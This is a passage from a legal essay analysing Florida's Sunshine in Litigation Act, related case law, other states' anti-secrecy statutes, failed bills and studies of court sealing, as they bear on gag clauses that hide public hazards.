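Subsection (5) preserves protection under chapter 688, Florida's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, for trade secrets that are "not pertinent to public hazards," which implies that pertinent ones may lose it. But the subsection does not expressly cancel a claim for misappropriation, and a state legislature could not cancel a claim under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, so the chemist would still be wise to leave the formula out of her email.

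Under subsection (7), if a party that wants to keep material secret files a motion and shows good cause, the judge must inspect the material in camera. If it concerns a public hazard or would help people protect themselves, the judge must allow disclosure, but only of the portion "necessary or useful to the public". In the cough syrup case, the judge would probably release the test results and withhold the formula. This procedure applies only to material that nobody has disclosed before, so it suits an employee who asks a court first better than one who has already posted the file.

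Subsection (6) lets any "substantially affected person" challenge an order or contract, and specifically includes representatives of the news media. They can file a motion in the court that issued the order, or sue for a declaratory judgment. A newspaper that wanted to interview the chemist could ask a court to declare her gag clause void before she broke it. But the newspaper would first have to know about the clause, which is difficult if the contract also forbids her to mention it, as OpenAI's exit agreement did. The Act doesn't define "substantially affected". Parents whose children took the syrup should qualify, but a curious member of the public might not.

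The law is stricter about settlements of claims against government. Subsection (8) voids any contract term that hides information about the settlement of a claim against the state or a local government, even if no hazard is involved, and anyone may challenge such a term. It exempts trade secrets, proprietary business information and anything that other laws keep confidential. The clause that Baltimore used against Ashley Overbey would probably be void in Florida even without a First Amendment argument. Under subsection (9), government bodies other than cities and counties must also publish a notice when they spend more than $5,000 of public money to settle a tort claim, unless a court has approved the settlement.

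### The expert who kept testifying

The leading decision on a private gag clause is *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit Co.* (2000), from Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, an intermediate appeals court. In 1992 David Stivers sued his former employer, a car dealership, and several other defendants, including Ford Motor Credit, which finances car sales and leases. Stivers also worked as an expert witness for consumers suing over the industry's credit practices.

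In February 1996 he settled with Ford Credit for $55,000. He promised not to serve as an expert witness in any investigation, lawsuit or administrative action involving the company, and not to name the company or discuss its financing and leasing policies in the media.

Stivers kept testifying anyway. Ford Credit sued for an injunction to enforce the ban on expert work. Stivers responded that the settlement violated the Act and asked the court to declare that it did. The trial judge ruled for Ford Credit without a trial, holding that economic fraud in car finance is not a public hazard.

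The appeals court agreed, though it admitted that the legislature had drafted the Act broadly. An instrumentality is a means of doing something, and the Act's examples include a "procedure". The legislature did not define "injury" or limit it to bodily harm, whereas the comparable Texas rule refers to public health or safety. On a literal reading, a lending practice that cheats borrowers is a procedure that has injured people and probably will again.

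But the court concluded from the word "hazard" and the history of the Act that a public hazard means "a tangible danger to public health or safety". Legislative staff had written in 1990 about settlements that hid dangerous products. Their main example was an Oregon case in which a jury found a Honda three-wheeler inherently unsafe, yet the evidence of its flaws went back to Honda under a protective order. Other Florida statutes nearly always used "hazard" for physical dangers such as fires, floods and radiation, although one called unemployment the greatest hazard of economic life.

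This is a sensible reading of "hazard", but it lets a company pay for silence about a fraud on thousands of borrowers without violating subsection (4). Another Florida appeals court took the same approach in 2002, in *State Farm v Sosnowski*. According to the Florida Senate's briefing, the court refused to set aside an agreed protective order covering an insurer's internal procedures because those procedures were relevant only to alleged economic fraud.

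It is less clear whether the Act covers sexual harassment. A harasser is a person who has caused injury and may do so again, but the injury is often psychological and the danger may be limited to one workplace. In *Smith v TIB Bank of the Keys* (1997), a Florida appeals court mentioned the Act in a dispute over a confidential harassment settlement but said it did not have to decide whether the Act applied.

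*Stivers* nevertheless helps employees who know about physical dangers. The court treated the Act as a possible defence to a private settlement that an adult had willingly signed for a substantial payment. Ford Credit won only because the secret was financial. If Stivers had been testifying about defective brakes, his promise would probably have been void to the extent that it concealed them, despite the $55,000 payment.

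Stivers might also have done better with a common-law argument, which the opinion does not mention. His promise covered government investigations, and in *Astra* and *Macktal* courts had refused to enforce promises of silence towards federal agencies. A judge might have distinguished those cases because Stivers was a hired expert and not a witness to the events, but the argument would not have required him to show that a loan was a hazard.

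### What happens to the balancing test

Under section 178 of the *Restatement*, a judge weighs secrecy against disclosure only if no legislation makes the term unenforceable. In Florida, subsection (4) makes any clause that conceals a public hazard unenforceable, so a judge who finds that a clause conceals one does not weigh secrecy against disclosure.

| Question | Common law, under section 178 | Florida's Act |
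|---|---|---|
| What defeats the gag clause? | A public policy that clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement | A finding that the clause conceals a public hazard or information about one |
| Do the company's payment and expectations count? | Yes | No |
| Does the company's misconduct count? | Yes, especially if it was serious and deliberate | No |
| Does it matter who received the information? | In practice, a great deal | Not under the text |
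| Is a financial danger enough? | Sometimes, as when an investor reports an agent's improper sales | No, after *Stivers* |
| Who may challenge the clause? | Usually someone who signed it | Any substantially affected person, including the news media |

The Senate's briefing describes an objection by Andrew Goldstein, a legal scholar, that the Act is a categorical ban with no meaningful exceptions. He argues that the protection for trade secrets excludes nothing in practice, because the Act applies only to information about a hazard. According to the briefing, however, a judge may release only the useful portion of a document, which leaves some protection for the rest. Shaw, in *Sunshine in litigation*, also thinks the legislature tried to balance the competing interests.

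Florida's legislature has already weighed secrecy against safety for all cases, so a judge can't reopen that decision because a particular secret is valuable. The judge still has to decide what counts as a hazard and which pages would help the public. These are mostly questions of fact, which are easier to answer consistently than whether one interest "clearly" outweighs another.

An employee may still find the facts hard to prove. If the lawful additive in the chemist's dispute is a public hazard, the clause would be unenforceable in Florida regardless of the cost of her study and the regulator's approval of the dose. But she would have to show that the additive has already injured someone, and a single study may not be enough. A common-law judge, by contrast, can give some weight to a serious but unproven risk.

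She can make both arguments, because Florida courts also recognise the ordinary public-policy defence and the Act doesn't abolish it. A careful lawyer would argue first that the clause is void under subsection (4), and then that enforcing it would harm the public even if the additive falls outside the statutory definition.

### Deciding what a court may seal

Most of the other decisions under the Act concern documents that a manufacturer has handed over in a lawsuit and wants to keep confidential. These decisions are still relevant to gag clauses because they show how a judge must decide whether something is a hazard.

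A judge has to hear from the manufacturer before lifting a confidentiality order under Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act. In *EI DuPont de Nemours v. Lambert* (1995), plant growers claimed that the fungicide Benlate had damaged their ornamental plants. They sued only for lost profits, and neither side introduced evidence before trial that Benlate had hurt people. DuPont gave the growers trade secrets under a confidentiality order. Florida's agriculture department and a local newspaper, the *Lakeland Ledger*, then invoked the Act to ask the judge to lift the order.

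The judge scheduled a trial on their request several times but postponed it each time. After a jury found for the growers, the judge declared Benlate a public hazard based on the evidence from the growers' trial and lifted almost the entire confidentiality order. The Second District Court of Appeal reversed because DuPont had had no chance to present evidence on whether Benlate was a hazard. The growers' victory was a poor substitute for that hearing, since proof that a chemical harms ornamental plants does not show that it endangers people.

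The judge also has to decide whether there is a public hazard before she seals anything. This rule came out of a long dispute about a Goodyear tyre that exploded and injured Ronnie Jones. A special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to help with the case, ordered Goodyear to produce documents, and Goodyear asked the court to keep them confidential as trade secrets. Jones's lawyer suggested that the special master check that claim, but Goodyear did not submit the documents for review. Jones then objected that the tyres were a public hazard. The trial judge thought it was too early to decide that question and sealed the documents until after the trial.

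The jury found for Jones, but the judge set its verdict aside. In 2003 the Third District Court of Appeal reinstated the verdict and ordered the trial court to lift the confidentiality order. Goodyear then asked for an in camera inspection, arguing that some of the documents concerned other tyres. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Jones* (2005), the same appeals court refused. It held that the trial judge should have considered the hazard before sealing the documents, but that Goodyear had waived its right to an inspection because it had requested the blanket order and benefited from it for five years.

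As a result, a manufacturer that obtained a broad confidentiality order might later be unable to defend keeping any individual document secret. Goodyear evidently learned from the experience. In *Goodyear v. Schalmo* (2008), people injured in a motor-home accident blamed a tyre whose tread had separated, and this time Goodyear objected when the trial judge proposed a blanket confidentiality order.

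The trial judge had wanted to let the parties label their own documents confidential and bring only unresolved disputes to court. The judge feared that the court would otherwise receive masses of technical records it could not understand. The Second District called this approach logical but contrary to the Act. A trial judge must act as a "gatekeeper" by reading the disputed documents and deciding whether they concern a public hazard before making them confidential.

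The rule is demanding because a judge must form a view before trial about whether a product injures people. This is often the question the jury will have to answer, and the jury may disagree. The Senate's briefing notes that some judges have passed the work to special masters, but under a 2001 decision judges need the parties' consent to do this. Still, delaying the decision is worse for the public. In *Jones* the documents remained sealed for more than five years, and anyone who bought one of the tyres during that time did so without the information in those documents.

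Manufacturers also complain that the Act gives plaintiffs too much leverage. Faegre Drinker's *Protecting Confidential Information and Avoiding 'Public Hazard' Labeling* (2020), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, warns that a company facing a public hazard allegation must go through a hearing that resembles a trial, give up confidentiality, or risk the label without a hearing. Shaw, who sympathises with injured plaintiffs, concedes that the threat of disclosure could force a company to settle a weak case. This probably does happen, but the threat is greatest when the documents look bad, and those are often the ones the public most needs to see.

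### The Ford Explorer order

An appeals court limited one tactical use of the Act. In 1997 a young man died when the 1996 Ford Explorer he was riding in rolled over. His mother sued Ford and won, but the Third District reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial. Her lawyers then asked the judge to declare the Explorer a public hazard and to prevent Ford from concealing any information about it. Ford had no pending request to keep documents confidential.

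Two days before a one-hour hearing, the mother's lawyers sent Ford a list of 223 other lawsuits and a sworn statement from a statistician they had not previously named as a witness. The judge declined to hear Ford's witnesses and reviewed documents that nobody had formally put into evidence. The judge's order declared three versions of the Explorer, from model years 1990 to 2000, to be public hazards. The mother's lawyers, some of whom were suing Ford in other cases, quickly circulated the order.

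The Third District quashed the order in *Ford Motor Co. v. Hall-Edwards* (2009). It held that a judge may use the Act to decide whether specific information should stay secret, but not to issue a general finding that a product is dangerous. The court said such findings would turn the phrase "public hazard" into "a tactical pejorative for counsel to use in other cases". Ford had also been denied a fair hearing, and the order covered models and years that had nothing to do with the accident.

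The mother was also subject to a confidentiality order from a federal court in Indiana, which was managing many lawsuits about Explorer rollovers. The Third District held that the Act does not override a federal order, and that she would have to ask the federal judge to change it.

This seems to conflict with *ACandS, Inc. v. Askew* (1992). Plaintiffs in Jacksonville wanted to use testimony that employees of an asbestos distributor had given in a Missouri case, but a federal court there had restricted its use in 1980. ACandS, which faced 262 trials in the same Florida court over the following eight months, asked the trial judge to enforce the restriction out of respect for the federal court. The judge refused, and the First District Court of Appeal let that decision stand. According to *Stivers*, the appeals court applied the Act when it did so.

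The two decisions are compatible because the requests were different. ACandS asked a Florida judge to help enforce another court's order, and conceded that the judge had no strict duty to do so. The mother in *Hall-Edwards* asked a Florida judge to release her from an order that she admitted she had to obey. Federal judges have generally held that they themselves need not follow the Act.

### Why gag clauses follow a different rule

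The court in *Hall-Edwards* also held that nobody can invoke the Act until a judge has made documents confidential or a defendant has asked a judge to do so. A company suing a former employee over a gag clause might cite this holding to argue that she cannot invoke the Act, because nobody has asked the court to keep anything confidential.

That would be a misreading, because the court was applying subsection (3), which concerns court orders, and cited that subsection for the requirement. In a footnote, it added that subsection (4) also invalidates contracts that conceal public hazards, though it was "not implicated in this proceeding". The requirement makes sense for court secrecy, since a judge with no order to issue or lift has nothing to decide, but a gag clause conceals information from the day someone signs it.

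Subsection (6) supports this interpretation because it lets an affected person sue for a declaration that a contract violates the Act. That right would be almost useless if a judge first had to issue a confidentiality order. The dispute in *Stivers* involved only a private settlement, and the court directly considered whether that settlement concealed a public hazard.

The requirement of a fair hearing probably carries over to contract cases. If the chemist's employer disputes that its syrup is dangerous, it should be able to call its own experts before a judge voids the clause. The decisions do not settle who has the burden of proof, but in a contract case it would normally fall on the chemist because she is raising the defence.

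She may need the company's internal records to meet that burden, and the company will probably hand them over only under a protective order. Subsections (3) and (7) then also apply. Under *Schalmo*, the judge must read the disputed records before sealing them. The company therefore has a good reason not to sue to enforce its gag clause, since the suit may lead to a public ruling on the documents it wanted to hide.

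She would have more difficulty with messages between the company and its lawyers. The court in *Hall-Edwards* noted that the Act does not mention attorney-client privilege, but did not decide whether privileged documents about a hazard can stay secret. A judge would be reluctant to infer that the legislature had abolished such an old protection without saying so.

### Is the Act constitutional?

According to Faegre Drinker, no Florida court had struck down the Act by June 2020, and *Hall-Edwards* (2009) was then the most recent opinion to analyse it. That decision is also the last citing case listed in Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 69.081* (2024). Trial judges may have applied the Act since 2009 without publishing an opinion, but the main constitutional questions remain largely untested on appeal.

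Carlton Fields' *Time For A Legislative Overhaul Of The Sunshine In Litigation Act* (*Florida Bar Journal*, May 2011) makes the fullest case against the Act. Wendy Lumish and Cristina Alonso, who wrote it, had represented Ford in the *Hall-Edwards* appeal. They argue that the Act's definition of a public hazard is unconstitutionally vague because nearly every product has injured someone and will do so again. Their examples are bicycles, aspirin and high-heeled shoes, and they cite a prediction that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen people over thirteen years. They also object that the Act does not specify whether injuries count if the user ignored the instructions.

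*Stivers* removed some of the uncertainty by excluding financial harm, but a toothpick is still a tangible danger to anyone who swallows one. A better reply to the objection is that the Act prohibits only concealment. Everyone knows that a toothpick can choke someone, and a contract that keeps toothpick-making machinery secret hides nothing about that risk. The objection is stronger for a product like aspirin, whose manufacturer may hold unpublished studies of a familiar side effect and cannot be sure whether its confidentiality agreements cover them. But the manufacturer risks losing a contract term, not going to prison, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

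William Partridge, who represented a group of Florida trial lawyers before the legislature, told Senate staff that the Act was meant to target continuing, hidden defects that the manufacturer knows about. He acknowledged that its definition of a public hazard is broader. The legislature could answer much of the criticism by writing his description into the Act. But an employee would then have to prove what her managers knew, which may be harder than proving that the product is dangerous.

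Goodyear made a related argument in *Jones*. It accepted that protecting the public from hidden hazards is a legitimate purpose, but claimed that disclosing its documents after the trial did not serve it, because the verdict had already made the hazard public. The court disagreed. Even after a verdict establishes that a tyre is dangerous, the sealed documents may still contain information that could help drivers protect themselves. The court held the Act rational and constitutional on that point. It did not consider whether the definition is too vague.

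Lumish and Alonso also argue that the Act takes private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property, and that the owner loses that property once others learn the secret. If a Florida judge allows a secret formula to be published because it relates to a hazard, the company gets no compensation.

Lauri Ross, a lawyer who represented the plaintiffs in *Jones*, replied that judges could already order a company to produce a trade secret when the need for it outweighed the interest in confidentiality. This is only a partial answer, because in ordinary litigation the company gives the secret to its opponent, usually under a protective order, and competitors never see it.

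*Monsanto* itself contains better answers to the takings argument. In a footnote on harmful side effects, the Court distinguished sales lost because customers were worried from sales lost to competitors. It also held that Monsanto had no claim for data it had submitted to the government after Congress announced the terms on which officials could disclose it. Florida has warned companies since 1990 that they cannot use contracts or court orders to keep information about public hazards secret, although these companies, unlike Monsanto, have not volunteered their secrets in exchange for a licence. The takings argument is therefore strongest when a judge releases a document that describes both a danger and a valuable process. Such cases should be rare because judges can limit disclosure to the portion useful to the public.

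The argument is even weaker against subsection (4). A judge who refuses to enforce a gag clause is declining to help the company punish someone for speaking, much as a court does under the common-law defence, and the state itself publishes nothing.

Companies could also invoke the Contracts Clause of the Constitution, which bars states from passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts. According to the Senate's briefing, freedom of contract has never been absolute, and the legislature decided it should yield when there is a public hazard. A simpler answer is that most gag clauses are too recent for the Contracts Clause to protect. Since *Ogden v Saunders* (1827), the Supreme Court has applied it only to contracts that already exist when a state passes a law. Nearly all employees now working in Florida signed their contracts after 1990, when the Act was already in force.

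The most serious objection to the Act may be a technical one. Under Florida's constitution, only the state's Supreme Court may make rules of court procedure, and its rules give trial judges discretion to protect trade secrets. The legislature can repeal such a rule by a two-thirds vote in each house, but the Act got 79 votes in the House of Representatives, one short of two-thirds. Lumish and Alonso argue that the Act is an invalid attempt to change court procedure, and note that the legislature filed it under "Miscellaneous Procedural Matters". House staff had anticipated this argument and replied that the Florida Supreme Court sometimes lets the legislature set policy on the disclosure of court records. The court in *Jones* did not decide the issue because Goodyear had raised it too late.

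The objection is strong against subsections (3) and (7), which tell judges when they may seal documents and how to inspect them, but weak against subsection (4), which voids contract terms that conceal public hazards. Subsection (4) changes what the parties owe each other, which is a matter for the legislature, and it would apply even if they never went to court. A Florida judge could therefore strike down the limits on protective orders and still refuse to enforce the chemist's gag clause.

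## What other states forbid, and whether secrecy bans work

A chemist who works outside Florida is much less likely to find a statute that voids her promise of secrecy. Virginia, Texas, Arkansas, Washington and Louisiana adopted rules against secrecy about public dangers between 1989 and 1995, but most of these rules apply only when there is a legal claim to settle or a lawsuit. Of the five, only Louisiana's could void a gag clause in an employment contract when no lawsuit is involved.

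| State | Dangers that count | What the law reaches | Who decides | Can secrecy still be justified? | Employment gag clause with no lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | A "public hazard", which the article does not define | Any agreement or contract; protective and sealing orders | A judge | Yes, for trade secrets and other confidential research, development or commercial information | Yes |
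| Washington | Products and toxic or hazardous substances that allegedly threaten others with similar injury | Orders and private agreements that end a claim for damages | A judge, on the evidence | Yes, if secrecy is in the public interest | No |
| Arkansas | Substances or conditions that may harm outsiders by affecting land, air or water | Contracts that settle a lawsuit | The legislature has already decided | No | No |
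| Texas | Matters with a probable adverse effect on general public health or safety, or on government | Court records, including some settlements and evidence that nobody has filed | A judge, after public notice and a hearing | Yes, if a serious interest clearly outweighs openness and the danger | No |
| Virginia | Any danger at issue in an injury or wrongful death case | Protective orders | The judge who permits lawyers to share evidence | Yes; the public learns nothing | No |

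### Louisiana's large exception

Louisiana's ban is in Article 1426 of the Louisiana Code of Civil Procedure (2011), titled *Protective orders*. The article mostly deals with the exchange of evidence in lawsuits, but paragraph D voids "any portion of an agreement or contract" that has the purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard. The wording suggests that the ban also covers agreements made outside litigation, because paragraph D doesn't mention a lawsuit, and paragraph E lets any substantially affected person or news media representative contest a contract that violates the ban. An employer could still argue from the ban's location that it covers only agreements made during litigation.

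Most of this closely follows Florida's Act, but the exceptions are very different. Florida protects trade secrets only if they are not pertinent to a public hazard. Louisiana exempts any trade secret "or other confidential research, development, or commercial information", even if people need that information to protect themselves. The chemist's test results are research that her company kept confidential, so on a literal reading, Louisiana would let the company enforce her promise to keep quiet about the poison.

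She could answer that this reading leaves paragraph D with almost no effect, since companies only need contracts to hide information that is still confidential. The same phrase appears earlier in the article, in the list of things a judge may protect during a lawsuit. Courts that apply such language to protective orders usually want some proof that disclosure would hurt the company competitively, and a Louisiana judge could require it here too. That seems the better reading, but relying on it would be risky. She could more safely rely on the ban for facts that nobody would call research, such as the number of customers who have complained of an injury.

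### Laws that begin with a claim

Washington's legislature passed a hazard law in 1993 and replaced it a year later, after businesses complained that it was too broad and vague and might force them to reveal trade secrets, according to a state legislative bill report. The replacement, *Product liability/hazardous substance claims* in the Revised Code of Washington, covers secrecy terms in a court order or private agreement that ends a claim for injury, death or property damage, even if nobody has sued. It doesn't cover an employment contract, which doesn't end such a claim, and it normally wouldn't cover a severance agreement, which releases claims about the job rather than about a product.

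Where the statute applies, a court may enforce secrecy only if it finds, based on the evidence, that secrecy is in the public interest. The judge weighs the public's right to understand the risk against the protection of trade secrets and confidential research, which the statute also treats as a public right. This test favours disclosure more than section 178 of the Restatement, under which a company wins a doubtful case. In Washington, a judge who can't decide which interest is greater shouldn't enforce secrecy, because the judge hasn't found that it serves the public.

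The statute also lets an outsider challenge a secrecy term and gives the court discretion to award damages, costs and attorneys' fees to the winner. An award could pay for a newspaper's lawsuit, but a newspaper that loses might have to pay the company's attorneys' fees.

An employee in Washington can still use the statute as evidence of public policy when a judge weighs her gag clause at common law. *Hazards to the public* in the Revised Code of Washington (1994) declares that people have a right to the information they need to protect themselves from alleged hazards. Her employer will cite another sentence in the same section, under which the confidentiality of trade secrets is also public policy and the law should prevent their "unnecessary disclosure". Because that sentence refers only to unnecessary disclosure, she has a reason to reveal the danger but leave out the formula.

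She may get more help from another Washington law, the Silenced No More Act of 2022, which applies directly to agreements between employers and employees. It mainly covers harassment, discrimination and unpaid wages, but it also voids promises not to discuss conduct that violates a clear mandate of public policy. Courts would have to decide whether that phrase covers a company that knowingly ships a dangerous product, and they seem more likely to decide that it does if the shipment is also illegal.

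The Arkansas Code's *Contracts--Environmental hazards--Limitations* (2024) voids any term in a lawsuit settlement that purports to restrict anyone's right to disclose "the existence or harmfulness" of an environmental hazard. It applies even if the hazard hasn't hurt anybody yet, and it has no exception for trade secrets. But it covers only a substance or condition that may affect land, air or water. If a factory's solvent leaks into a neighbour's well and the neighbour sues, the factory can't make silence about the leak a term of the settlement. If the engineer who found the leak had to sign a gag clause when the factory hired her, the statute doesn't apply to that clause, and she has to rely on the common law.

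Texas dealt with the problem through a court rule. Rule 76a, which the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *Side-by-Side Comparison of Rule 76a* (2022) sets out in full, presumes that court records are open. A party who wants to seal a record must show a specific, serious and substantial interest that "clearly outweighs" both the presumption and any probable harm to public health or safety. The party must also show that nothing less restrictive would work. The word "clearly" favours disclosure here, the opposite of its effect in section 178.

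The Texas rule's definition of court records includes some documents that nobody has filed. An unfiled settlement agreement counts if it restricts disclosure of matters that probably endanger the public, although the parties may hide the amount paid. Anyone may intervene to oppose sealing, and the company has to post a public notice of the hearing. But the rule opens records and does not void promises, so it does little about a gag clause that has never been part of a lawsuit.

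Two of the justices who had to approve Rule 76a, Gonzalez and Hecht (1990), called it "excessive" in their *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*. They accepted the case for openness mainly for papers that a party chooses to file. The court returned to the problem in 2021, after a jury found that Title Source had wrongly taken trade secrets from HouseCanary, a property-data company. In Justice Busby's opinion in *HouseCanary, Inc. v. Title Source, Inc*, the court held that HouseCanary could not use trade secret law to avoid the rule altogether when seeking to seal the evidence. Hecht, by then chief justice, objected that HouseCanary must now "fight the whole world" to protect what Title Source took.

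In 2022 the court's advisory committee considered a draft that would have reversed much of the rule. The draft presumed that information covered by a confidentiality agreement met the standard for sealing, and anyone who objected would have had to show at a hearing that sealing would probably harm public health or safety. A law professor at Texas Tech University urged the committee to reject the draft, partly because it conflicted with the federal presumption of public access. The draft would also have let companies create their own grounds for sealing, since an employer could benefit from the presumption by having its staff sign gag clauses. The court does not seem to have adopted it.

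Virginia's statute limits secrecy the least. The Code of Virginia's *Limiting further disclosure of discoverable materials and information* (1989) lets a lawyer in an injury case share evidence covered by a protective order with a lawyer in a similar case, if the judge agrees and the second lawyer promises to obey the order. This can save the next injured family years of work, but the evidence stays hidden from their neighbours, who may own the same product.

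Outside Louisiana, a company will argue that legislators who banned secrecy only in settlements meant to leave employment contracts alone. A judge should still treat these bans as modest evidence that the state values disclosure of physical dangers.

### Bills that failed

The most ambitious recent attempt was California's Public Right to Know Act, which Senator Connie Leyva introduced in February 2022. It would have voided settlement terms that hid facts about a defective product or environmental hazard if the danger was likely to cause "significant or substantial bodily injury or illness, or death" (Office of Senator Connie M. Leyva, *The Public Right to Know Act of 2022*, 2022). According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill covered arbitrations as well as court cases, but only where someone had sought damages. It would not have directly helped an employee who had only signed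 a gag clause when hired.

The law firm DLA Piper (2022) warned that the bill could discourage settlements, raise the cost of litigation and expose proprietary information, although it acknowledged that companies could still protect trade secrets and settlement amounts. The state Senate passed the bill in May. In June an Assembly committee removed the language letting anyone sue over a violation, and exempted many lawsuits over faulty cars unless someone had been hurt, as Phoenix (2022) describes in *California Bill Would Prohibit Settlement Agreements Keeping Certain Information Secret*. The bill still fell short on the Assembly floor on 29 August, and Consumer Reports urged members in *Calif. Assembly has one final chance* to pass it before the session ended two days later. They did not, and LegiScan's record of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1149* (2022) lists it as dead.

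Washington's legislators had also tried to widen their own law. *ESB 5886* (2009) would have replaced its references to products and toxic substances with the broader term "public hazard", but the statute still has the 1994 wording.

Members of Congress regularly filed versions of a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act from 1990, according to the Florida Senate's 2011 review, but none became law. *The Public Dimensions of Court-Based Processes* summarises the 2005 version, which would have limited federal judges' power to restrict disclosure of evidence the parties exchange, or to approve settlements that restrict such disclosure. There is no sign of the bill in the Congress that began in January 2025. Senator Grassley's *Sunshine in the Courtroom Act of 2025* has a similar name but is about cameras in federal courts.

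Even the federal bill would have done little for employees, because it governed what judges could order, not private contracts. A researcher at an AI company in California or Washington therefore can't expect much from this kind of legislation unless its supporters write it differently.

### How often courts hide hazards

Sponsors of these bills say secrecy regularly conceals dangers, and opponents say it rarely does. Both can cite credible figures, because researchers have counted different things.

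The lowest figure, less than half of one per cent, comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004), in *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, examined 288,846 cases and found 1,270 with sealed settlements. Anyone could still read the complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's accusations, in 97 per cent of those. Rates varied a good deal between the 52 districts in the sample. Puerto Rico's was 3.3 per cent and Hawaii's 2.2 per cent, according to *Not keeping a secret*. About 30 per cent of the sealed settlements were in personal injury cases, as the judiciary's newsletter reported in *Sealed Settlements Relatively Rare in Federal Court* (2004).

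The count seems reliable, but it covers only settlements filed with a court and sealed by a judge. Most parties never file their agreement. They sign it and the plaintiff drops the case, so the gag clause never enters the court record. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that confidential settlements are common. Reagan (2006), in *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements*, adds that the amount paid is typically the only thing a sealed settlement keeps out of the court record. This is somewhat reassuring, but a complaint contains accusations made at the start of a case, and the internal memos and test results that might prove them usually emerge later.

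To look for that later evidence, Reuters reporters used machine learning to search records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. Judges had allowed sealed material in at least 65 per cent of product liability cases, Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*. A sealed document may be only a patient's medical record, so the reporters then spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product cases from the previous 20 years. Reuters (2019) reported that judges had sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of them. In 85 per cent of the cases with such information, the judges gave no explanation.

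These numbers are much more worrying than Reagan's, but they describe a special group of cases. Reuters chose the largest litigation over widely used products, where hazards are most likely to turn up, so the numbers don't imply that half of all product cases hide a hazard. The reporters also could not read most of the sealed material. They inferred its content from public descriptions and from passages the lawyers had left unredacted, and some of it may have shown a risk that regulators already knew about. However, the reporters recorded only clear instances and probably missed others.

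Regulators may have known too little. Only three of the 55 cases had protective orders that specifically allowed sharing information with regulators, according to Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators*. A lawyer who finds evidence of a deadly defect may therefore need a judge's permission to show it to the agency responsible for the product.

The newest study, Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026), examines how carefully judges consider requests for secrecy. It summarises an analysis of more than two million federal civil cases. Judges granted about 90 per cent of motions to seal, and about three quarters of them were unopposed. The researchers read more than 600 sealing orders and found that roughly half cited no legal standard. Many of the rest cited "good cause", the lenient test for protective orders, although most federal appeals courts require a compelling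 reason to seal a court record.

A high success rate for sealing requests doesn't prove that judges are careless, since lawyers may ask mainly when they have good grounds. About 10 per cent of cases that reached summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, had at least one sealed document, but ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026) points out that whether this is too much is subjective. The missing legal standards are harder to excuse, because a judge who had weighed secrecy against public safety would normally say so and apply the right test.

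Part of the explanation is that judges get little guidance. Only eleven federal districts (12 per cent) have a local rule with a specific sealing standard that meets their appeals court's requirements for civil cases, according to research excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The other part is that neither side has much reason to object. Companies want secrecy, and plaintiffs' lawyers told Reuters that fighting it would prolong the case and cost their clients money. Stanford Law School's researchers recommend a federal rule requiring compelling reasons for sealing, and lawyers' fees for outsiders who successfully oppose it.

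None of these studies counted gag clauses in employment contracts. Courts usually learn of such a clause only when an employer sues over it, and employers have no reason to sue employees who obey. Nobody knows how many hazards these contracts conceal, and the evidence from court cases, which at least have dockets, is only a rough guide.

### Whether bans change anything

Florida has the longest experience with a broad ban, but a 2011 Florida Senate review found that lawyers did not invoke the Act often and rarely used it against private agreements. Shaw had earlier suggested that the Act might not be widely known. The review also cites Roma Perez, a commentator who blames the low use on the Act's failure to specify what procedure a judge should follow.

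The review is weak evidence about the Act's effect, because it relied on conversations with practitioners and counted neither lawsuits nor contracts. The Act could also have worked without anyone citing it in court, if Florida manufacturers stopped demanding silence about dangerous products because they knew the promise was void. It is equally possible that they kept demanding it and people obeyed. This seems more likely with employees, who seldom ask a lawyer whether a form contract is valid. Finding out which happened would require comparing settlements from before and after 1990, most of which the parties keep private.

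South Carolina offers a test of whether limits on secrecy stop cases from settling. In 2002 the state's federal judges adopted a rule against sealing any settlement agreement filed with the court. Critics predicted that more cases would go to trial, but Joseph Anderson, the chief judge who had proposed the rule, later said this had not happened.

Anderson's experience is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule does not cover protective orders or agreements that the parties keep to themselves, so a company that wanted silence could avoid filing its agreement. Federal trials were also becoming rarer nationwide in those years, which would have hidden a small increase caused by the rule. South Carolina's judges never tried anything like Florida's ban on private promises, though supporters of wider bans sometimes list the two states together, as Leyva's office did.

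The Los Angeles study of California's STAND Act found little sign of harm to settlement. It is better evidence because that law did apply to private settlements, but there is no comparable study for dangerous products.

### Miller and his critics

Arthur Miller's 1991 article remains the fullest defence of confidentiality. He was responding to what he called an intense national campaign for a presumption of public access. He thought such a presumption would take away judges' discretion to protect litigants. Lawyers can demand almost any document from an opponent, including trade secrets and embarrassing personal records that may never matter at trial. Miller feared that, without confidentiality, one side could force the other to settle by threatening publicity.

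A Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that publicity about unproven allegations misleads the public and harms the company, according to Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019). Al Cortese, a retired lobbyist for court secrecy, told Reuters that a company's files remain private even when they are part of a public court case.

Miller's critics answer that taxpayers fund the courts and that courts exist to do more than settle private disputes. They also point to later victims, who, as Garfield complained, suffer because someone else was paid to stay silent.

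Miller's position was strong in 1991, when he correctly wrote that claims about hidden hazards rested mainly on anecdotes and that statistical data was "completely nonexistent". Levine and Girion quoted this passage to explain why they had begun their investigation. Miller's case against a fixed rule relied partly on the assumption that judges use their discretion carefully, and research since then has seriously weakened that assumption.

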